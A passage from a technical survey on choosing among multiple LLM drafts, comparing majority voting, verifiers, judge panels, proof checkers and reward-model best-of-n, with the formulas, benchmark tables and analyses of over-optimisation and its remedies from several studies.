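The selected answer is correct when a correct draft outscores the other $n-1$. For a draft with score $s$, the probability that all the others score lower is $H(s)^{n-1}$, which is close to zero for large *n* except at the highest scores. A scorer can therefore be good on average and still select badly if it gives a few wrong drafts top scores.

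Iyengar tested this with drafts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a score that combined several judges and reward models. On MATH500, returning the top-scoring draft gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 drafts, while picking at random among the drafts that judge models accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scoring draft was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% using a single judge call per draft.

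The comparison with voting comes down to two kinds of disagreement. A scorer can *rescue* a problem by picking a correct draft where the vote is wrong, or *overturn* one by picking a wrong draft where the vote is right. Let $m$ be the share of problems where the vote is wrong but a correct draft exists, and $v$ the share where the vote is right. If the scorer rescues a fraction $r$ of the first group and overturns a fraction $e$ of the second, the change in accuracy is

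$$\Delta = m\,r - v\,e.$$

In most of the studies below, $v$ is several times larger than $m$, which puts the scorer at a disadvantage. With $v = 0.7$ and $m = 0.1$, a scorer gains 5 points by rescuing half of the lost problems but loses 5.6 points by overturning 8% of the right votes.

### Where selection falls below voting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted rescues and overturns directly in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*. They used 183 tasks from DisasterBench, in which a model must plan a disaster response by chaining some of 26 tools, such as flood mapping or damage assessment, and passing the right outputs from one to the next. They drew eleven pools of plans from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, most with 32 or 34 plans per task.

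In every pool, voting chose a wrong plan on 18 to 34 tasks for which a correct one was available. Most of these were real mistakes rather than quirks of grading. In 57 of the 60 cases the researchers examined, the winning plan used a wrong tool or routed information wrongly. In one Qwen3.5-9B run, the number of tasks with a correct plan in the pool rose from 107 with one draft to 159 with the full set, but the number that voting got right stayed between 124 and 129 from four drafts onward.

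Chen and colleagues then gave a verifier the tool specifications and the three most popular plans for each task. Across nine of the pools, the vote was wrong in 181 cases where a correct plan was in the top three. The verifier picked the correct plan in 90 of them, compared with 66 expected from a random choice. But it also overturned 175 of the 1,141 votes that had been right, or about 15%. It therefore introduced more errors than it corrected, and accuracy fell in eight of the nine pools. To break even with the same 90 corrections, it would have had to overturn fewer than 8% of the correct votes.

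The same study shows that differences in prompts can distort comparisons between selection methods. With GPT-4o-mini, a tree-search method found correct plans on 153 tasks, against 139 for ordinary sampling. With the tree search's prompt, ordinary sampling found correct plans on 154.

Small models judge their own answers poorly. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. In the best-of-8 condition, the model wrote eight solutions, read all of them in one prompt and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct. Taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions gives a clean comparison, because only the method of choosing differs. The table shows percentage accuracy.

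| Generator and judge | Problems | One sampled draft | Model picks from eight | Vote over the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

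At the two smaller sizes, the solution the model chose was hardly better than a single draft, and for the 3B model it was slightly worse. On MATH500, the 3B model's choices contained 56% more errors than the answers chosen by voting. The smallest model chose the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, so much of its judging was a preference for that position. At 7B, the gap between the model's choices and voting shrank to between one and two points, too small to distinguish from chance with 150 questions.

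Mirzaei also compared seven prompting methods with voting at equal token counts, including the tokens used for critiques and checks. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Self-selection trailed voting by 4.9 to 14.1 points at the two smaller model sizes and by about 2.5 points at 7B. Methods in which the model rewrites its own answer did not close the gap in the same way as model size increased, and they were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind at 7B.

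This is evidence against one low-compute form of checking by small, older models. Scoring each solution separately, or training the judge, might work better. Lee and colleagues' trained outcome judge beat voting by about ten points on average with 16 drafts.

### Selecting or solving

A strong verifier can beat the vote by working out the answer itself, even if it is poor at selecting among drafts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these two abilities by running each verifier twice on questions about long videos, once with the generator's drafts and once with only the video and the question. The difference in accuracy measures how much the drafts helped.

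On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option questions, Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight drafts per question. A single draft was right 55.6% of the time and a vote among the drafts 58.9%, while coverage, the share of questions with at least one right draft, was 78.8%. Phi-3.5-V, a weak verifier, scored 32.5% on its own and 51.8% when choosing among the drafts, still below the vote. GPT-5.6 Sol gained less, going from 54.1% to 62.0%, but beat the vote by 3.1 points. This lead is doubtful because verifiers sometimes gave an answer that was in none of the drafts, and it was no longer significant after excluding those answers and correcting for multiple tests. The 20-point gap between the vote and coverage also seems to overstate what better selection could gain, because eight random picks from six options would include the right answer 77% of the time.

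Selection contributed little to the study's largest gains over voting. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, GPT-5.6 Sol raised accuracy from 79.1% to 88.5%, removing 45% of the voting errors, but it scored only about a point lower when it answered without seeing the drafts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 87.2%, but it scored about a point higher without another model's eight drafts, so a developer with access to Muse would have done better to ask it directly.

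On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, using Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol as verifiers lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 1.6 points, respectively. The verifiers had few errors to correct and many right answers they could overturn. A large gap between coverage and voting accuracy did not predict whether verifiers would beat the vote. They did so on TempCompass, where the gap was about 11 points, but not on MLVU-Test, where it was about 14.

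### Where selection beats voting

Giving judges a narrower question seems to help. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) run a knockout tournament among the drafts. In each match, up to five prompted judges compare two solutions side by side, each on one aspect, such as logical soundness, edge cases or unit conversions. Every judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its preference changes with the order, the program assigns its vote at random. The solution with more votes advances.

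Guan and Du tested this with eight drafts per problem on 93 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition run by Harvard and MIT students. GPT-5.2 wrote the drafts, and the judges used the smaller GPT-5-mini. The tournament solved 37 problems (39.8%) and majority voting solved 25 (26.9%), so the tournament made 18% fewer errors. A trained reward model solved 28. When the same judges approved or rejected each solution separately, they solved 34, and the tournament's three-problem lead could be chance. Comparing solutions in pairs was not enough by itself to reach 37, since a tournament that simply took five votes on which solution was better solved only 29.

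The gain on HMMT was smaller with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 50.5% to 54.8%. The tournament beat voting in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. One of the widest margins was on a chess task, in which the model must complete an unfinished move with any legal square. GPT-5.2 got 57.3% right with one draft, 52.7% with voting and 70.0% with the tournament. Voting probably did worse than a single draft because several squares can be legal, so the right answers split the vote.

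Guan and Du also sorted the tournament's results by cause, this time with 16 drafts per problem. The table gives percentages of problems.

| Generator and problems | Answered correctly | No correct draft | Correct draft not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 41.9 | 57.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 59.1 | 34.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.0 | 34.3 | 13.7 |

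For GPT-5.2 on HMMT, the tournament chose a correct draft in 97% of the cases where there was one. Almost all the remaining errors occurred where the generator had produced no correct draft, so no scorer could have fixed them. In single matches, the judges preferred the correct solution to a wrong one only 82.9% of the time. At that rate, a lone correct draft among 16 would win all four of its matches only 47% of the time. So when GPT-5.2 could solve a problem at all, the pool probably held several correct drafts.

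On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions in many subjects, the tournament chose a correct draft only 55% of the time when GPT-5.2 had produced at least one. Guan and Du used the multiple-choice part of the benchmark, so some of the correct drafts were probably guesses, with reasoning no better than that of the incorrect drafts.

PRMs trained on logic can also beat the vote, though there is less evidence for this. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built training data with a symbolic prover. They started from a correct chain of deductions, put a known error into one step, checked that the faulty step did not follow from the earlier ones, and recomputed the rest of the chain as if it did. The PRM therefore learns from pairs of solutions where the location of the first error is known for certain.

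The researchers then used the process reward model (PRM) to choose among eight solutions from Qwen-2.5-7B on seven logic benchmarks, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. Average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 54.0% for voting, a 16% reduction in errors. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight, was 80.0%. A scorer adapted to mathematics reached 61.0%, so little of the gain over voting can be credited to the new training data. Results varied widely by task. On an object-tracking task, the PRM scored 56.2% and voting 31.3%, but on the language-inference benchmark ANLI, voting led by 80.2% to 69.1%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B can't settle the comparison because the reported voting scores are inconsistent. The paper gives voting an average of 57.4%, just below the PRM's 59.1%, but its voting scores for the seven tasks average 60.9%. On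 one task, the voting score is higher than coverage, which is impossible.

### When correct answers are in the minority

If rescues are what a scorer has to offer, it should help most where most of the drafts are wrong. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested this with an unusual scorer. Korman trained a second model to run in the opposite direction from the generator, reading the problem and the answer and writing the reasoning. Its score for a draft is the average log-probability of the draft's $T$ reasoning tokens, given the draft's own answer:

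$$s = \frac{1}{T}\log q(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{problem}, \text{answer}).$$

The inverse model tended to ignore the answer when trained only on correct solutions. Korman therefore added a penalty that applies unless correct solutions to a problem get a clearly higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Scoring a draft takes one pass through the model and does not require the true answer.

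The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and it wrote 32 drafts per problem. Korman measured selection only on problems with both right and wrong drafts, since the choice makes no difference on the others. In Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers into a target, the inverse model picked a correct draft 96.9% of the time and voting 75.3%. This removed 87% of the selection errors. On GSM8K the figures were 76.5% and 75.4%, a difference within noise. Splitting the problems by whether more than half the drafts were right explains both results:

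| Problems | Number | Inverse model (%) | Majority vote (%) | Random draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct drafts in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Countdown, correct drafts in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, correct drafts in the minority | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K, correct drafts in the majority | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the inverse model got about 27 more problems right than voting when correct drafts were in the minority, and about 23 fewer when they were in the majority. On Countdown, it got hundreds more right in the first case and no fewer in the second.

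Countdown is an easy case for this scorer because its answer is a full arithmetic expression, which shows far more of the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. On Countdown, choosing the draft with the shortest reasoning gave 86.9%, because failed attempts tend to run long. A few lines of code could also check a Countdown answer exactly. On GSM8K, choosing by the generator's own confidence was no better than choosing at random (63.1% against 63.8%).

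Ideally, a program would keep the vote when most drafts are right and use the scorer when most are wrong, but it can't detect which case applies. A narrow vote is the obvious clue, and Chen and colleagues let their verifier override the vote only when the two leading plans were close. This prevented most of the harm, but even the best cut-off, chosen with hindsight, gained only four cases across the nine pools, and a cut-off chosen on other runs lost one. Many of the wrong answers had won by a wide margin. On one task, 25 of GPT-4o-mini's 32 votes went to the same faulty plan, although the pool also contained a correct one.

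## What an unreliable verifier does to the result

A verifier's mistakes limit how much extra drafts can improve accuracy. If a program returns any draft the verifier accepts, accuracy levels off below 100%. If it returns the highest-scoring draft, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of drafts grows.

### The ceiling on accept-or-reject filtering

Suppose a program samples up to $n$ drafts and returns the first one that the verifier accepts. Let $p$ be the probability that a draft is correct, $t$ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct draft, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that a draft is correct and passes is $a = tp$, and the chance that a draft passes at all is $s = a + f(1-p)$. Iyengar proves that, if the drafts are independent, the program returns a correct one with probability

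$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one draft passes, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of passing drafts that are correct. It doesn't depend on $n$, so the chance of success can't exceed $a/s$ however many drafts the generator writes. The formula also holds if the program draws all $n$ drafts and picks one of the passing ones at random.

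The table shows what this means for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. All figures are percentages.

| Drafts | Coverage, $p = 0.3$ | Success, $p = 0.3$ | Coverage, $p = 0.03$ | Success, $p = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 83 | 69 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 97 | 78 | 26 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 95 | 22 |

The ceilings are 79% and 22%. On the harder problem, a hundred drafts almost certainly include a correct one, yet the program usually returns a wrong one. The odds explain why:

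$$\frac{\text{correct drafts that pass}}{\text{wrong drafts that pass}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

Wrong drafts outnumber correct ones 32 to 1 on the harder problem, and this verifier improves the odds that a draft is correct only ninefold. Accepting every correct draft would raise the ceiling from 22% to 24%, while cutting $f$ from 10% to 1% would raise it to 74%.

False positives matter less when there are few drafts. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most $nf$, where $n$ is the number of drafts and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With 20 drafts and $f = 0.001$, the loss is at most two percentage points. False rejections reduce success most when there are few drafts, because few or no alternatives remain. In one test, a language model estimated the probability that each repair by a software agent on SWE-bench Verified was correct. With a single attempt per issue,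 discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's budget planner therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

### Incomplete tests

Software tests are the standard example of a verifier with false positives. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more test cases.

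Among programs that had passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. For many weaker models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited resampling couldn't close the gap. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The faulty programs included one that turned decimals into whole numbers, one that mishandled an empty list and one that was too slow on large inputs.

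Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth $-c$, and returning nothing is worth 0. Returning a passing program is then worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With $c = 4$ that is 80%, just above the 79% ceiling in the example. At this penalty, the best limit on HumanEval was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the main analysis, even though the calculation treated computing as free. A large enough penalty reduces the best number of attempts to zero.

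These models are now old, but Iyengar returned to their programs in 2026 and calculated $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. On HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose with accuracy across 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.97). Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' study, but they calculated the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is lower for strong models.

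A stronger model's wrong programs can pass more often even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 5%. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because its wrong programs are nearly right, but it makes far fewer of them.

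Reward models show a similar effect, but it is easier to correct because they have a threshold that can be reset, unlike a pass-or-fail test. Iyengar compared wrong answers to MATH500 problems from two Llama-3.1 generators, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger generator's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

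### Drafts that pass only after many attempts

On any one problem, the chance that a passing draft is correct is $a/s$, no matter how many drafts failed before it. Across a set of problems, however, a long run of failures is a sign that the problem is hard, and on hard problems a larger share of passing drafts is wrong.

Suppose the generator solves half the problems 60% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct draft and 10% of wrong ones. A draft that passes on the first attempt is correct 83% of the time. One that passes only on the fifth attempt is correct 42% of the time, because by then most of the easy problems already have an accepted answer. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false positives on HumanEval also rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models. They could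 not explain the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck mathematics solutions that had been sampled as training data and accepted by a verifier. The experts judged 28% to be wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. When language models did the same check on the last group, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model flagged only 24.4% of the solutions and Qwen2.5-72B only 12.6%. Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of false positives rises with every extra attempt, assuming the verifier accepts wrong solutions at the same rate on every problem.

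In another test, they replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and counted how often the generator produced a solution that matched a false answer. The rate was 4.3% with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with 16. After four rounds of training, the model trained on the 16-attempt data was still more accurate, at 19.1% against 12.7%. Two attempts per problem had produced only about a quarter as many training examples, so the benefit of the extra correct examples seems to have outweighed the harm from the extra false ones.

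### Judges that make the same mistakes

One way to reduce false positives is to accept a draft only if most of several judges approve it. This works well if the judges make their mistakes independently, but language models often accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's MATH500 data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judge models.

Adding judges can even lower the ceiling. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the probabilities that a majority of $k$ judgements accepts a correct draft and a wrong draft. Going from one judgement to $k$ lowers the ceiling exactly when

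$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when majority voting raises the acceptance of wrong drafts by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. One of Iyengar's examples has a generator that is right 40% of the time. Judges always accept 90% of its correct drafts and never accept the other 10%, so voting changes nothing for these. Among the wrong drafts, 60% are plausible enough that each judgement accepts them with probability 0.75, while the rest pass with probability 0.05. One judgement accepts 47% of the wrong drafts. A majority of very many judgements accepts all the plausible ones, which is 60%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

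Voting helps when individual judgements of correct drafts are unreliable but right more than half the time. If each judgement accepts any correct draft with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many judgements accepts nearly all of them, and the ceiling in the same example rises from 46% to 53%.

Both cases occur in the real data. On MATH500, replacing one judgement with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average barely changed, and success changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA's science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, which raised success by 1.2 percentage points with four drafts and by 4.8 with 64.

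A simple formula estimates how much information a panel provides. If the errors of any two of $k$ judges have correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) it was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

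As $k$ grows, $k_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$. No matter how many judges of the same kind were added, the first panel would be equivalent to at most five independent judges, and the second to fewer than three. A different kind of check, such as running a program, would probably help more than another language model.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker nearly removes the ceiling because it accepts no wrong proofs, except when the problem statement has been mistranslated. With $f = 0$, every draft that passes is correct, and the success formula becomes $1-(1-tp)^n$. For the harder problem in the first example, this raises the success rate with a hundred drafts from 22% to 94%. The checker may still reject correct proofs, for instance by running out of time, but this only increases the number of attempts required.

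Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that filter drafts with a verifier, and eight of them use a proof checker. One of the eight is *Large Language Monkeys*, in which coverage also rose steadily on formal proofs. When coverage rises on these proofs, so does the success rate, because the proof checker can identify a correct proof when one is generated.

### How picking the top score can backfire

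Best-of-*n*, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* drafts, has a different weakness, because drawing more drafts can make an error more likely. Suppose that 1% of a generator's drafts are wrong but get the highest scores, perhaps because they share a feature that the scorer overrates. Among 100 independent drafts, the chance of at least one such draft is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and best-of-*n* returns one whenever any appear.

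Suppose also that 40% of drafts are correct and get middling scores, and the remaining 59% are wrong and get low scores. Best-of-*n* succeeds if the pool contains a correct draft and no flawed high scorer, which has probability

$$0.99^n - 0.59^n.$$

The chance that the selected draft is correct is 40% with one draft, 91% with eight and 37% with 100. Beyond eight, each additional draft is more likely to introduce a flawed answer with a high score than to supply the first correct answer. This is called *over-optimisation*, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality stops rising or falls. Under accept-or-reject filtering, by contrast, the chance of success on a given problem never falls as the number of drafts grows.

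Iyengar's general result is that, as $n$ grows, the accuracy of best-of-*n* approaches the share of correct drafts among those with the very highest scores.

### How accuracy changes with the number of drafts

The pressure that best-of-*n* puts on the scorer has a simple measure. Replace each score by its percentile $u$, from 0 for the lowest-scoring drafts to 1 for the highest. A single random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, whereas the winner of $n$ drafts has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

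$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is an upper bound for the texts themselves. With natural logarithms, it equals 0.6 for $n = 4$, 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 5.2 for $n = 512$. Its slow growth can make a large $n$ seem safer than it is. From 4 to 100 drafts, the bound grows about sixfold, while the chance of picking a draft from the top 1% of scores rises from 4% to 63%.

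Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same density to study how true quality changes with $n$. Their theorem covers selection rules with a single setting, such as $n$, where raising the setting always shifts probability towards higher scores. As the setting rises, average true quality must follow one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper calls over-optimisation inevitable, although its theorem allows quality to rise throughout.

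The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows true quality to be any bounded function of the score. Suppose drafts are correct only if their scores lie between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-*n* then succeeds 30% of the time with one draft, 39% with two, 3% with 20 and 99% with 5,000, so accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The example with 1% of flawed high scorers meets this condition, and its accuracy has a single peak.

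Where there is one peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of drafts with both their scores and their true quality $r(u)$. It finds the $n$ at which the slope of average true quality is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

It can also tune softer rules such as soft best-of-*n*, which picks a draft at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, so a small $\lambda$ gives all drafts nearly equal chances. The researchers tested these rules on general instructions, using small reward models as scorers and a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Tuning found the peak in quality when over-optimisation occurred, but when relying on a small model's scores lowered quality from the start, the best setting was to ignore them.

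### Limiting how much a score can count

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how good any selection method can be with an imperfect scorer. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's drafts. Their coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rarely the generator writes the responses that an ideal method would return. This differs from "coverage" in the sense of the probability that at least one of $n$ drafts is correct. If the ideal method returns a random correct draft, and each draft is correct with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$, so a generator that is right one time in ten has $C = 10$.

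They measure the shortfall in expected true quality compared with the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. For best-of-*n* with enough drafts, it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As the number of drafts grows, the first term shrinks because a good draft becomes more likely, while the second grows because the scorer has more chances to make an extreme mistake. In the earlier example, the scorer is off by about 1 on 1% of drafts, so $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01, and the second term reaches 1 at $n = 100$. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows as fast as the second term.

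Choosing the best $n$ balances the two terms, but the guarantee is still weaker than it could be. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the best guarantee for best-of-*n* is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit for all methods falls by the same factor, but the best-of-*n* guarantee falls by a factor of only about 100. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a related analysis of approximately correct verifiers, in which the generator's coverage and the verifier's error rates together determine the exact loss.

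Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, nearly reaches the first limit. It works in two stages:

1. It draws $n$ drafts and calculates a cut-off $\lambda$ from their scores, such that the average of $\max(0, (\text{score}-\lambda)/\beta)$ over the drafts is 1. The developer sets $\beta$.
2. It goes through a set of drafts and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $\lambda$. It returns the first draft it accepts, or one more random draft if it accepts none.

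This rule can make a draft at most $M$ times as likely as it was under the generator, where $M = (\text{highest possible score} - \lambda)/\beta$. If $M = 5$, the flawed 1% of drafts make up at most about 5% of the results for any $n$, whereas best-of-100 returns a flawed draft 63% of the time. Under this rule, generating more drafts makes the sampling more exact but doesn't strengthen the preference for high scores.

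Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by generating up to 8,192 drafts per problem with the small model Phi-3-Mini and scoring them with four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single draft.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, best-of-*n* | GSM8K, alternative | MATH, best-of-*n* | MATH, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
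| Gemma-RM | 2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM | 7 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of rule. Many of the differences between the rules are within statistical error. The comparison also favours the alternative rule, because the researchers picked the best $\beta$ for it but fixed $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-*n*. They give a theoretical reason for the small gap, which is that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen $n$ already comes close to the best possible guarantee when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect the alternative to have a larger advantage where the grading also covers the reasoning.

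### Penalising unusual drafts

A cap treats all high-scoring drafts alike, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of drafts that look unfamiliar, since a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary drafts. At selection time, the network predicts well on familiar drafts and badly on unusual ones, and its squared error becomes a penalty:

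$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}.$$

Training the network requires problems and sampled drafts but no correct answers. Larger networks predicted the activations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted them well for unusual drafts and so did not penalise those drafts.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, OASST as the reward model, and up to 512 drafts. They trained the penalty on GSM8K drafts only. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy with 512 drafts, in percent.

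| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, selecting from 512 drafts by the reward model alone left 38% more errors than selecting from the number of drafts that worked best. Adding the penalty removed 34% of the errors at 512 drafts. It also removed 16% of the errors at the best number of drafts, so it helps more than drawing fewer drafts alone would.

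On the other two problem sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking draft worked better than combining the two criteria. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, choosing by the reward model was right only 1.7% of the time with 512 drafts. The MATH500 accuracies are also surprisingly low, given that Qwen2.5-3B, a model of similar size, scored 55.7% with one draft in Mirzaei's tests. The researchers say the penalty favours drafts in the required answer format, so formatting may partly explain both the failures and the gains.

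### When accuracy keeps rising

Over-optimisation depends on the drafts with the highest scores. Adding drafts does no harm if, throughout the score range, higher-scoring drafts are correct at least as often as lower-scoring ones. An exact checker meets this condition, and some imperfect scorers come close enough for the numbers of drafts that developers use. With the combined score in Iyengar's MATH500 data, for example, accuracy was higher with 64 drafts than with four. In the software-repair data, choosing the highest-scoring repair beat every fixed threshold at each number of attempts from two to 16.

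The clearest falls in accuracy come from weak scorers. OASST, the reward model behind the main GSM8K results in both studies, has 1.4 billion parameters, and the two newer reward models that Yu and colleagues tried were even smaller. With the 7-billion-parameter Armo-RM, Huang and colleagues found a 13.1% improvement at 8,192 drafts, although accuracy may have been higher with fewer drafts. None of these experiments used a current frontier model as the scorer, so they can't show whether such a scorer would cause a fall, or at how many drafts.

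## Rejecting and regenerating single steps

Step rejection gives an unreliable scorer more chances to make mistakes than best-of-*n* does, because the scorer has to judge every step, usually before there is an answer. But the generator doesn't have to finish solutions that have already failed.

### Accepting steps in proportion to their scores

LATTS, the method of Uscidda and colleagues, builds a solution one paragraph at a time:

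1. The generator writes a draft of the next step from the current prefix.
2. A scorer gives the draft a score $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below $r$, the draft joins the prefix. Otherwise the program deletes the draft and asks for another.

A stricter version drops the random number and accepts any draft that scores at least a fixed threshold $\delta$.

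Random acceptance changes the generator's probabilities in an exact way. If the generator writes draft $s$ with probability $p(s)$, a single trial produces $s$ and accepts it with probability $p(s)\,r(s)$. The program repeats until it accepts something, so the accepted step is $s$ with probability

$$\frac{p(s)\,r(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,r(s')}.$$

The denominator is the average score of a draft, which is also the chance that a trial ends in acceptance. The expected number of trials is therefore one divided by the average score. Suppose the generator has three possible next steps:

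| Draft | Generator's probability | Score | Product | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.47, so the program needs 2.1 trials on average. Draft A, the generator's most likely draft, falls from 60% to 26%, so the program still ends up with a low-scoring step about a quarter of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude A, leave B at 75% and C at 25%, and take 2.5 trials on average.

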